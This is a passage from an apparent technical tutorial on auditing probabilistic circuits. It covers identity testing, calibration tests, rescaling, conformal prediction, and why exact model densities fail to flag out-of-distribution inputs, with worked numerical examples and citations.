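The auditor might instead use identity testing, which asks a yes-or-no question about the whole distribution when Q is known and P can only be sampled. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) defines the task as distinguishing P = Q from TV(P, Q) ≥ ε with error probability at most δ. For a fixed δ, this takes about √n / ε² samples, where n is the number of possible outcomes. For 100 yes-or-no variables and ε = 0.1, that is 2⁵⁰ / 0.01, or about 10¹⁷ samples, up to a constant factor. Collecting that many at a million per second would take more than 3,000 years.

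*Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (Onak, 2009) gives the standard example of why the square root appears. Q is uniform over all n combinations, and P is uniform over a random half of them. The total variation distance is 0.5, but a sample from P looks just like a sample from Q as long as no combination repeats. Repeats help distinguish P from Q because they are twice as common with half as many combinations. They begin to appear after about √n draws, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

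*Differentially Private Testing of Identity and Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2017) notes that √n / ε² samples are enough for any known Q, and that no test can do better when Q is uniform. Testing a circuit that puts nearly all its probability on a few thousand combinations would take far fewer samples.

The question is also too strict. No learned circuit equals P exactly, so an auditor would rather know whether Q is close to P. Daskalakis and colleagues worked out how the cost depends on the definition of "close" and "far", which in their tables is the number of samples needed for a one-in-three chance of error:

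| What the test tells apart | Samples, up to constants | 100 yes-or-no variables, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| P = Q from TV ≥ ε | √n / ε² | 10¹⁷ |
| χ² ≤ ε²/4 from TV ≥ ε | √n / ε² | 10¹⁷ |
| TV ≤ ε/2 from TV ≥ ε | n / ln n | 10²⁸ |
| P = Q from KL ≥ ε² | no number is enough | none |

The last row holds because P can give a probability of 10⁻¹² to a combination that is impossible under Q. The KL divergence is then infinite, yet a million records will almost certainly not contain that combination. But testing for a large KL divergence is possible for some Qs, such as the uniform distribution.

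The χ² divergence in the second row is Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x). Because it divides by Q(x), it heavily penalises a model that underrates rare events. The circuit that puts a one-in-a-thousand accident at one in a million has a total variation distance of only 0.001, but its χ² divergence is about 1, far above the 0.0025 that counts as close when ε = 0.1. The circuit is therefore neither close nor far, and the test may accept or reject it. Accepting "close" models requires no extra samples under this definition, but only because it excludes many models that total variation would count as close.

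### What structure and better access save

Testing needs far fewer samples if P is known to have a simple structure. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a result by Daskalakis and Pan on Bayesian networks, which specify each variable's distribution given a few others, called its parents. If two such networks are far apart and no variable has more than Δ parents, then their distributions differ on some group of Δ + 1 variables. The tester therefore only has to check small groups, and the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables instead of exponentially.

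This saving depends on an assumption about P, so an auditor has to be careful with it. With one parent per variable, the relevant groups are pairs, and the tree in the coin example passes every check on pairs even though it is 0.45 away from P. In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know the right value of Δ, and the independence assumptions are usually what the auditor wants to check.

Better access to P also helps. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) describes two kinds. In the first, the tester can draw samples and also look up the probability of any combination, and the number of samples no longer depends on n. In the second, the tester can draw samples from any chosen subset of combinations, and comparing P with a known Q takes about 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, or on the order of a hundred for ε = 0.1. Neither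 kind is available for traffic or factories, because a day's record doesn't include its true probability, and nobody can request a day on which one of two exact combinations of 100 variables must occur.

Both kinds of access are realistic if the thing being imitated is itself a model, as when a circuit serves as a surrogate. Pote and Meel (2021), in *Testing Probabilistic Circuits*, built a test for two known circuits, Q₁ and Q₂, around the identity

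TV(Q₁, Q₂) = average, over x drawn from Q₁, of max(0, 1 − Q₂(x) / Q₁(x))

The program draws combinations from Q₁, evaluates both circuits on each, and averages the results. In the coin example, with the repaired four-product circuit as Q₂ and the tree as Q₁, half the draws have a ratio of 0.1 and contribute 0.9, and the other half contribute 0, so the average is 0.45. The test's formula requires 3,506 draws to tell a distance of at most 0.05 from one of at least 0.15 with a 5% chance of error, regardless of the number of variables. The test was correct on all 475 benchmarks and finished each within an hour.

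Very small distances need many more draws. The alarm-type question above required a distance of at most 0.0005, and distinguishing that from 0.001 would take about 140 million draws. Computing the distance exactly is #P-complete even for two single products. Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction*, give a method that can estimate even a tiny distance to within, say, 10% of its value. It works up through the variables and keeps only a small weighted set of partial combinations, chosen so that the total difference stays approximately right however the combinations continue. It runs in polynomial time if both circuits are smooth and their product nodes split the variables according to the same tree. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean 4.

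These methods compare Q with another model, not with P, so a small distance between the two models doesn't show that either is accurate. Two circuits trained on separate halves of the coin data would be almost identical, yet both would be 0.45 from P. A large distance is more informative because, by the triangle inequality, if two circuits are 0.3 apart, at least one of them is 0.15 or more from P.

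### Checking the one answer directly

Total variation distance is so hard to test because it covers every event at once. An auditor who cares about one question can collect fresh records in which the evidence holds, count how often A occurs, and compare that frequency with the circuit's answer. This check works the same way regardless of the number of variables, the circuit's structure, or the reason it might be wrong.

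Suppose 600 of 1,000 fresh rainy records contain a jam. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. Here the interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 0.57 to 0.63. The rain circuit's answer of 0.7355 is well outside this range.

For the alarm pattern, 400 cases are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 0.05, whatever its value. The pattern occurs in 1% of records, so the auditor needs about 40,000 records, which is a lot for one question but negligible next to 10¹⁷. A large error takes far fewer records to detect. A thousand records contain about ten alarms, and if nine of those end in failure, the circuit's answer of 10% is untenable, because nine or more failures would have a probability of only about one in a hundred million if that answer were correct.

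If the outcome never occurs in N independent cases, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/N (the rule of three). An event with rate r has probability (1 − r)ᴺ of never occurring in N cases, and this falls to 5% when r is about 3/N. If there is no accident in 3,000 cases, the accident rate is therefore below about 0.1%, with the same confidence. That isn't enough to support a circuit's claim of one in a million, which would take about three million cases without an accident. The claim is easier to refute, because a single accident in 3,000 cases would have a probability of only 0.3% if the claim were true.

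By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 records are enough to estimate one unconditional probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Estimating a thousand of them at once, with the same accuracy and overall confidence, takes 2,120 records, less than three times as many. The auditor should fix the list of probabilities in advance. Someone who computes a thousand ordinary 95% intervals and reports the worst mismatch will find about fifty of the circuit's answers outside their intervals even if the circuit is perfect.

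With such a list, the auditor can also compare circuits on the questions people will ask. *Learning Bayesian Nets that Perform Well* (2013) defines a score for this, the average squared difference between a model's answers and the correct ones over a set of queries, and notes that KL divergence does not depend on which queries people ask. If nine of ten questions about the coins are about single variables or pairs and the tenth is about the flag given both coins, the tree's average squared error is 0.45² / 10, or about 0.02. If all ten are about the flag given both coins, it is about 0.2. The tree's KL divergence is 0.495 in both cases.

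The count is reliable only if the cases come from the setting where the circuit will be used, were not used in training, and are independent. For example, 3,000 readings from one machine in one quiet week may amount to little more than a single case.

Ordinary sampling is still impractical for evidence that occurs once in a million records, because collecting 400 cases would take 400 million records. The auditor can sometimes search for the evidence directly, for example by asking every factory with the same machine for its records of that alarm. This works as long as nobody selects the cases by what happened next. If staff log the alarm only when a failure follows, the measured failure rate will be 100% whatever the true rate is.

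## Testing whether the stated probabilities match frequencies

An auditor can check the answer to one question by counting outcomes only if the same evidence occurs many times. A traffic circuit that receives thirty yes-or-no readings has about a billion possible combinations of them, so an auditor with 1,000 records will rarely see one twice. A calibration test instead pools cases that have different evidence but received similar probabilities.

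### The procedure

The auditor first lists the queries that people will use, because calibration has to be tested query by query. The probability of a jam given all thirty readings can match the frequencies while the probability given only the hour doesn't. Circuits make it cheap to test several queries, since one complete record supplies a case for each. The auditor hides the values that are not part of the evidence, queries the circuit and compares the answer with what happened. (Hiding values at random doesn't imitate a sensor that loses high readings, so real gaps make better test cases if the outcomes are known.)

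As with a direct count, the cases have to be fresh ones from the right setting. The auditor sorts them into groups, usually called bins, by stated probability, and compares each bin's average stated probability with its frequency. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| Stated probability of a jam | Cases | Average stated | Frequency of jams | Frequency minus stated (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
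| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 250 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 (−0.18 to 0.02) |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.15 (−0.23 to −0.07) |

Only the last interval excludes zero. Five intervals give five chances of a false alarm, but the last one still does so at 99% confidence (−0.26 to −0.04). This circuit is overconfident about likely jams, and a driver who relies on a stated 90% will be wrong one time in four.

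Errors in the recorded outcomes can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If 5% of the outcomes are recorded wrongly at random, events with a true probability of 0.99 will appear to happen 94% of the time. *LWCal* (2026) gives suspicious outcomes less weight to correct for this. Some recorded outcomes are themselves probabilities, such as an inspector's estimate of 0.7. Rounding that estimate to "yes" makes a correct stated probability of 0.7 look 0.3 too low. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes a measure that uses such estimates directly.

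### A single number for the gaps

People often compress the table into the expected calibration error, or ECE, the average size of the gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |frequency in bin − average stated probability in bin|

For the table above, this is only 0.035, even though the bin that matters most to a cautious driver is off by 0.15. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, would reveal this, but the gap in a bin with few cases may be mostly due to chance.

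The ECE also depends on the bins. Errors can cancel in a wide bin. If half the cases in a bin have a stated probability of 0.62 and a frequency of 0.72, and the other half have a stated probability of 0.68 and a frequency of 0.58, the average stated probability and the overall frequency are both 0.65, so the gap is zero. Narrow bins contain few cases, so their frequencies differ from the stated probabilities by chance, and the ECE includes these differences as error. A perfectly calibrated circuit would have an average ECE of about 0.02 with the five bins above, and about 0.07 if the auditor split each bin into ten.

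An auditor therefore needs to know what a perfectly calibrated circuit would score on the same cases. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate this, called consistency sampling. A program draws a simulated outcome for every case from the stated probability, recomputes the ECE and repeats this many times. In the traffic example, roughly one round in twenty would give an ECE above 0.035, so the ECE alone is borderline evidence of a fault. The last bin is much stronger evidence, because its frequency is five standard errors below the stated 0.90.

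Other measures avoid bins, but they give different values. A table in *h-calibration* (2025) lists several measures of one classifier's calibration error, and the values range from 0.064 to 0.100. The measures can also rank models differently. Isotonic regression, a repair described below, had a lower error than histogram binning, another repair, on the standard ECE (0.033 against 0.047) but a higher error on a kernel-based measure (0.027 against 0.020). *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports the ECE with 10, 15 and 20 bins beside a smooth version, which is a sensible precaution for an auditor too. An auditor can conclude very little from a single ECE reported without the number of bins and cases.

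### The same evidence counted three times

Overconfidence often comes from a false independence assumption. Suppose a machine is faulty half the time, so the prior odds of a fault are even. Each of three sensors raises an alarm with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is sound. One alarm therefore multiplies the odds by 9, its likelihood ratio. But all three sensors read the same probe, so they always agree.

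A developer fits a circuit with a sum node over "faulty" and "sound" and a product node under each, which treats the sensors as independent once the machine's state is known. Maximum likelihood gets every single sensor right. When all three raise an alarm, though, the circuit multiplies the odds by 9 three times:

Q(fault given three alarms) = 729 / 730 = 0.9986

The second and third alarms add no information, so the true odds are 9 to 1 and the true probability is 0.9. When all three alarms sound, the circuit gives a 1 in 730 chance that they are false, but they are actually false in 1 of every 10 cases. More records would not help. With ten copied sensors, the circuit's odds would be about 3.5 billion to one.

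A calibration test reveals this quickly. Among 100 machines with three alarms, about ten are sound, whereas the circuit's answer implies that probably none are. An accuracy test would miss the problem, because the circuit still classifies 90% of machines correctly, which is the best anyone can do with these sensors. The problem matters to a manager who skips inspections whenever the stated probability of a fault is below 0.5%. The circuit gives 0.14% for a machine with three quiet sensors, so the manager skips all such machines, and one in ten of them is faulty.

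This circuit is a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that the features are independent within each class. In *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Naive Bayes*, Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026) call the method "famously over-confident", citing a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. On three large tables, they measured ECEs of 0.060, 0.108 and 0.119 for the standard version. Better estimates of the individual frequencies lowered the first two by about a third but did not change the last, which came from a table with 118 features. On that table, the ECE fell to 0.071 only when they also multiplied each feature's log-probability by a weight, which was smaller for less informative features. Overcounted evidence would explain this, since a weight of 1/3 on each of the three copied sensors would make them count as one.

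Relaxing the independence assumption helped more generally. Nguyen and colleagues compared their improved naive Bayes with an average of models in which each feature also depends on one other feature. The average had the better Brier score (defined below) on 29 of 31 data sets.

### Calibrated and useless

An answer can match the frequencies and still be useless, like the tree's 0.5 for the flag in the coin example. The Brier score can detect this. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Jürgens and colleagues explain that it splits into a calibration part, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and frequencies, and a refinement part, which reflects how unpredictable the outcomes remain among cases with the same stated probability. Lower is better for both parts, as it is for log-loss.

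| Forecast of a fault | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| Copied sensors counted three times | 0.0097 | 0.09 | 0.0997 | 0.661 |
| Copied sensors counted once | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.325 |

Someone who ignores the sensors and always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The overconfident circuit has a far better Brier score because it separates faulty machines from sound ones, but its log-loss is hardly better than always answering 0.5, since each confident mistake has a loss of ln 730, or 6.6. *LWCal* warns that a method can reduce the ECE by flattening probabilities while making decisions worse, and accepts an improvement in ECE only if the Brier score and log-loss don't get clearly worse.

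### Calibration measured in circuits

Peharz, Trapp and colleagues didn't measure calibration in 2018, but d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues did in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026). They fitted circuits to 29 tables and computed the exact probability of each row's label given all its features. They compared the circuits with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and with an ordinary neural network trained only to predict the label.

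| Model | ECE, five larger tables | Accuracy, five larger tables | ECE, 24 small tables | Accuracy, 24 small tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 0.013 | 0.847 | 0.078 | 0.784 |
| XGBoost | 0.010 | 0.854 | 0.056 | 0.840 |
| Neural network | 0.019 | 0.853 | 0.146 | 0.822 |

On the larger tables, with 8,000 to 65,000 training rows, the circuits were almost as well calibrated as XGBoost. On the small tables, with at most 2,000 rows in total, they were clearly worse than XGBoost but better than the neural network. Since the inference was exact, the difference comes from the fit.

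The comparison between models is more informative than the raw numbers. The small tables left at most 400 rows for testing, and in the traffic example even a perfectly calibrated circuit would score about 0.03 on 400 cases. Each figure in the table is also an average over the middle half of the data sets, so bad calibration on one or two data sets would barely change it. d'Hondt and colleagues reported each model at the size that scored best overall, which makes them all look slightly better.

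These tests covered only the probability of the label given every feature. People often choose circuits for other queries, where some values are missing or the target is a feature, and these results don't show whether the stated probabilities match frequencies for those queries.

### Good on average, wrong for particular evidence

Pooling reduces the data a calibration test needs, but it can also hide errors. Suppose the circuit gives a failure probability of 0.3 to 200 machines, half of them indoors and half outdoors. If 50% of the outdoor machines and 10% of the indoor ones fail, the overall frequency is 30% and the circuit passes the calibration test, even though its answer is 0.2 too low for every outdoor machine and 0.2 too high for every indoor one.

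The remedy is to test each pattern of evidence that would lead to a different decision. With 100 machines per group, the standard error at a stated 0.3 is 0.046, so a gap of 0.2 is more than four standard errors. An auditor who tests 20 patterns can keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% by flagging only gaps of more than about three standard errors, which in groups of this size means 0.14 or more. The auditor will still miss smaller errors and errors in patterns that nobody thought to list, so it makes sense to start with the patterns where a mistake would do the most harm.

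If the outcome has more than two values, the auditor should also ask which probabilities the developer tested. Jürgens and colleagues rank the usual definitions of calibration. The weakest, confidence calibration, checks only the probability of the most likely class, while the strongest, distribution calibration, checks all the class probabilities together. Suppose the circuit gives "sound" 0.6, "worn" 0.3 and "broken" 0.1, but the frequencies among machines given these probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The circuit passes the weakest test, although these machines are broken three times as often as it predicts.

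### Rescaling the answers

If a circuit fails the test, the usual repair is to adjust its answers without changing the circuit. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant fitted to held-out cases. Platt scaling fits a slope and a shift to the model's score. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve of any shape from stated probabilities to frequencies, so it is more flexible but needs more cases. In the table from *h-calibration*, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.076 to 0.018.

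For the three copied sensors, a temperature of 3 is exactly right, because it turns odds of 729 to 1 into 9 to 1. Suppose we add a fourth sensor that is equally accurate and independent of the others. If all four raise an alarm, the true probability of a fault is 0.988, but a temperature of 3 gives 0.949. If the first three raise an alarm and the fourth does not, the true probability is 0.5, but a temperature of 3 gives 0.81. No single temperature can correct both. Isotonic regression could correct both in this example, because the circuit ranks the cases correctly. But no rescaling can separate the indoor machines from the outdoor ones, because they have the same stated probability.

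Rescaling also destroys the consistency that makes a circuit attractive. Suppose Q(A=1) = 0.5, and a developer rescales the two conditional probabilities of B=1 to 0.8 when A=1 and 0.3 when A=0. By the law of total probability, the three numbers imply

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

If the developer separately rescales the probability of B=1 to 0.5, the answers become inconsistent. Someone who accepted bets at all four probabilities could lose 0.05 per unit staked whatever the outcome, as in the Dutch book argument.

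A developer who needs only one query can rescale its answer and label the result as no longer coming from the circuit. If people ask many queries, it is better to repair the circuit and refit it. For the copied sensors, this means replacing each product over three sensors with a sum node over two cases, "all three raise an alarm" and "all three stay quiet". The new circuit gives 0.9, and all its answers come from one distribution.

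### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach, returning a set of possible outcomes that contains the right one at least, say, 95% of the time, even if the model is wrong. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) gives the standard recipe, called split conformal prediction. With n held-out cases and a tolerated error rate α:

1. Score each held-out case as 1 minus the circuit's probability for the outcome that occurred.
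2. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, return every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is at or below the cut-off with probability at least 1 − α. This holds whether or not the circuit is accurate.

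With 999 held-out machines and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 950th score. The circuit with copied sensors scores about 0.0014 on about 900 machines and 0.9986 on the 100 or so that it gets wrong, so the cut-off is 0.9986 and every set contains both "fault" and "no fault". The guarantee holds, but the sets are useless, because no prediction from these sensors is right 95% of the time. With α = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.0014 and each set contains one outcome, which is right 90% of the time.

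Deliberate tampering violates exchangeability. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for image classifiers by combining conformal prediction with probabilistic circuits, which are written from rules rather than learned from records. One neural network recognises stop signs, another recognises octagons, and a circuit encodes the rule that stop signs are octagonal, with a weight that sets how strictly the rule applies. Suppose an altered image of a speed-limit sign gets a stop-sign probability of 0.9 but an octagon probability of 0. With the weight of 1.5 used in the paper's experiments, the circuit lowers the stop-sign probability to 0.67.

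Kang and colleagues then calculate how far an attacker could move each score by changing an image up to a fixed amount, and use the worst case to set the cut-off. They tested this on road signs, small photographs and animal pictures, with a target of 90% coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer). Under attack, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target, while COLEP's stayed above it. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes or to a new kind of sign.

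For an auditor with a learned circuit, the main weakness of the coverage guarantee is that it holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this average is over the data used to build the sets and the new case. Coverage averages 90% if it is 98% for 90% of cases and 18% for the other 10%, and those 10% could all share the same alarm pattern.

*Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (2024) gives a lower bound on its method's coverage for a particular input. The bound is the target coverage minus the total variation distance between the true and modelled distributions of the outcome for that input, minus a further error term. For the alarm pattern that precedes failure 90% of the time under P but 10% under Q, the distance is 0.8, so with a 90% target the bound is at most 10%.

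The held-out sample can also be unrepresentative by chance. With 99 held-out cases and a 90% target, coverage varies from sample to sample around the target, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Where coverage is critical, *Conformal Structured Prediction* (2024) recommends a stricter guarantee that holds with high probability for the particular sample used, though it produces larger prediction sets.

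Like the test for missing values, a conformal set can't replace a probability in a decision that depends on a threshold. If a 95% set contains only "no failure", the risk of failure could be 0.1% or 4%.

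## Why an exact density does not show how familiar an input is

Direct counts, calibration tests and conformal sets all need cases from the setting where people will use the circuit. Their results don't carry over to out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, so an auditor would like a warning when one arrives. The circuit's density seems to provide one. The circuit computes the exact density of any complete record, and training raises the density around the training records. Since the total probability stays at 1, the density elsewhere has to be lower on the whole, so a low density should mark an unfamiliar input.

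The idea of using a model's density to judge how familiar an input is goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, and for years it was widely assumed to work. In 2018 a group at DeepMind tested it on images and found that it could fail completely.

### House numbers denser than the training photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used Glow to score CIFAR-10 photographs left out of training, photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection, and images of a single colour. The scores are in bits per dimension, so a lower number means a higher density.

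| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, unseen | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| A single colour | 0.589 |

Summed over the 3,072 values in each image, the house numbers scored about 2,300 nats higher on average than unseen photographs, and the single-colour images about 6,100 nats higher. The whole range of house-number scores was higher, so a few odd images didn't cause the difference. A rule that rejected low densities would have rejected the photographs first.

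The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 against 1.833), with models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet, a large, varied photo collection, and with PixelCNN, another neural network that gives exact likelihoods. Averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed the gap, which was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. But the effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher density.

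Exact densities therefore didn't prevent the failure, and Ventola and colleagues found that circuits aren't reliably robust to unfamiliar inputs either. Glow gives house numbers a higher density than photographs, yet it never generates house numbers when sampled. A calculation with a much simpler model shows how both can be true.

### A bell curve in a hundred dimensions

Let Q be a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions: 100 independent readings, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is a very small circuit, a single product node over 100 inputs. Its log density is

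ln Q(x) = −91.9 − ½ × (squared distance of x from the centre)

The squared distance is the sum of 100 squared readings, each of which averages 1, so it averages 100. If every reading had half the spread, a standard deviation of 0.5, the squared distance would average 25.

| Record | Squared distance | ln Q |
|---|---|---|
| The centre, all readings 0 | 0 | −91.9 |
| Data with half the spread, on average | 25 | −104.4 |
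| Data from Q itself, on average | 100 | −141.9 |

The log density is 50 nats higher at the centre than at a typical record, but only about one draw in 10¹⁵ comes within half the typical distance of the centre. Moving from distance 5 to distance 10 multiplies the density by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the volume of a thin shell at that distance by about 6 × 10²⁹. The probability of a shell is roughly its density times its volume, so a draw is about 3 × 10¹³ times as likely to land in the shell at distance 10 as in the one at distance 5.

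The data with half the spread score 37.5 nats higher on average than data from Q. The scores of Q's records have a standard deviation of about 7 nats, so a rule that flags the lowest 1% of densities would flag almost none of the unfamiliar records. Yet those records are easy to distinguish from Q's, because the 100 readings within each one have a spread of about 0.5 instead of 1.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained their result in much the same way. The house-number images in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs, but their variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a restricted version of Glow, they derived an approximate formula in which this lower variance gives SVHN the higher density whatever the network's parameters are. When they faded images towards grey, which lowers the variance, the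 densities rose as predicted.

### Checking for typical scores instead of high ones

If both very low and very high densities are unusual for a model, the auditor could flag both. A distribution's typical set contains the records whose log density is close to the average. For the Gaussian, these records form a shell at a distance of about 10 from the centre. A rule that accepts log densities within 15 nats of the average, −141.9, would accept about 95% of ordinary records and reject both the centre and nearly all the data with half the spread.

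*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a test for batches of inputs. The test compares a batch's average score with the average for the training data, and uses held-out data to decide how large a difference to allow. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of 1%. But the test needs a batch of inputs all from the same source, and an auditor with a single odd record doesn't have one.

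The test also fails when unfamiliar data get average scores. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average score of CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the training average than that of unseen faces, so no threshold could separate the two reliably. The test has the same weakness with the Gaussian. A record with one reading of 10 and 99 readings of exactly 0 has a squared distance of 100 and a typical score, even though the Gaussian implies that only about one record in 10²¹ should have any reading ten standard deviations from its mean.

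Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that any test that reduces an input to one number will do no better than chance against some other source, even if the model is perfect. For example, draw two independent readings from standard bell curves and flip the sign of the second whenever their signs differ. The two readings now always have the same sign, but the original model gives each pair the same density as before. So an auditor has to decide what kinds of strange input to look for before choosing a test.

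They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Consider 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails. The typical set excludes the all-heads sequence and includes sequences with close to 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads would keep the set the same size and make it more probable, so being small and highly probable can't be the reason to prefer the typical set. This is a fair criticism of the theory behind the test, but a score far above anything in the training data is still a good practical reason to look at an input.

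### Simple inputs and low entropy

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found that high-scoring images tend to be simple. Among many image collections scored by one model trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single colour scored highest and random noise scored lowest. In a controlled experiment, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels and scaled the result back up to full size, and the density rose as the images became simpler. They also measured complexity by the size of each image file after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9, so sorting the images by compressed size, smallest first, would have given almost the same order as sorting them by density, highest first.

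Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size from the model's score, with both in bits per dimension. A higher result means a more suspicious image. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under Glow, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.609 to 0.931 for traffic signs, though images of traffic signs are not simple. The correction helped much less with images like those in the training set. Under PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose only from 0.526 to 0.535 for CIFAR-100, which is similar to the training set but has more categories, and fell from 0.642 to 0.589 for TinyImageNet, another photo collection.

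Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a reason why simplicity should matter. As with held-out records from P, the average log score of records from some other source R combines an entropy and a KL divergence:

average ln Q(x) = −H(R) − KL(R‖Q)

The auditor cares only about the KL divergence, but the score also depends on the entropy of the new source, which has nothing to do with Q. In the Gaussian example, halving the spread of 100 readings makes them unfamiliar, and the KL divergence lowers the score by 31.8 nats. Halving the spread also makes the readings more predictable, and the drop in entropy raises the score by 100 × ln 2 = 69.3 nats, for a net gain of 37.5 nats.

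This also explains why the compressor works. It acts as a second model B, and subtracting the log score under B from the log score under Q cancels the entropy of the new source on average, leaving KL(R‖B) − KL(R‖Q). The subtraction works well if Q is close to P and B describes the new data not much worse than it describes the familiar data.

The identity always holds, so entropy affects every comparison of densities between two sources. But entropy can't fully explain the house numbers, for a reason Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge. If house numbers could never occur among the CIFAR-10 photographs, a perfect model of those photographs would give them a density of zero, KL(R‖Q) would be infinite, and no difference in entropy could offset that.

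### Errors that cost almost nothing in training

Zhang and colleagues start from that point. They conclude that the fitted models are wrong about house numbers, because nobody would expect a house number to appear among photographs of animals and vehicles, however many one sampled. They then use a counting argument to explain how a good model could be so wrong.

Suppose P is spread evenly over a million images and gives no probability to 10,000 strange ones. A fitted model Q moves 1% of the probability to the strange images. Each strange image now has a probability of one in a million and each real image has 0.99 in a million, so every strange image scores higher than every real one. Yet the average log-likelihood of real images is only about 0.01 nats lower than under P, and the total variation distance between P and Q is only 0.01. If there were 100 strange images instead of 10,000, the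 same 1% would make each about a hundred times as probable as a real one, and the log-likelihood and total variation distance would be unchanged. A small set of inputs can therefore have very high scores with little effect on the held-out likelihood.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, describe the continuous version. The local intrinsic dimension of a point is the number of directions in which the data around it vary. For example, a mixture in three dimensions could have two bell curves, far apart, each with standard deviation 1 in its wide directions and a very small standard deviation ε in its thin ones. The first is wide in two directions, so its local intrinsic dimension is about 2. The second is wide in only one, so its dimension is about 1, and it has a small weight δ. The density at the centre of the second is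 about δ / ε times the density at the centre of the first. If δ is one in a million and ε is 10⁻⁸, the second is 100 times as dense at its centre, but only one sample in a million comes from it.

Their detection method estimates the intrinsic dimension that the model gives to the area around an input. It accepts the input as familiar only if both the density and the dimension are high enough, and they report that it matches or beats the best earlier methods built on the same models. A low dimension explains how the model can have a high density in places it never samples from. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, offer one explanation of why house numbers fall in such a place. They found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate to one another and not much about what an image shows, so house numbers get high densities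 because their neighbouring pixels are smooth.

Zhang and colleagues also found direct evidence that better solutions exist. They trained a model with an extra penalty on the density of particular unfamiliar images, which lowered those images' scores while the likelihood of familiar images stayed high. The network could therefore reject those unfamiliar images, but ordinary maximum-likelihood training had not found a solution that did.

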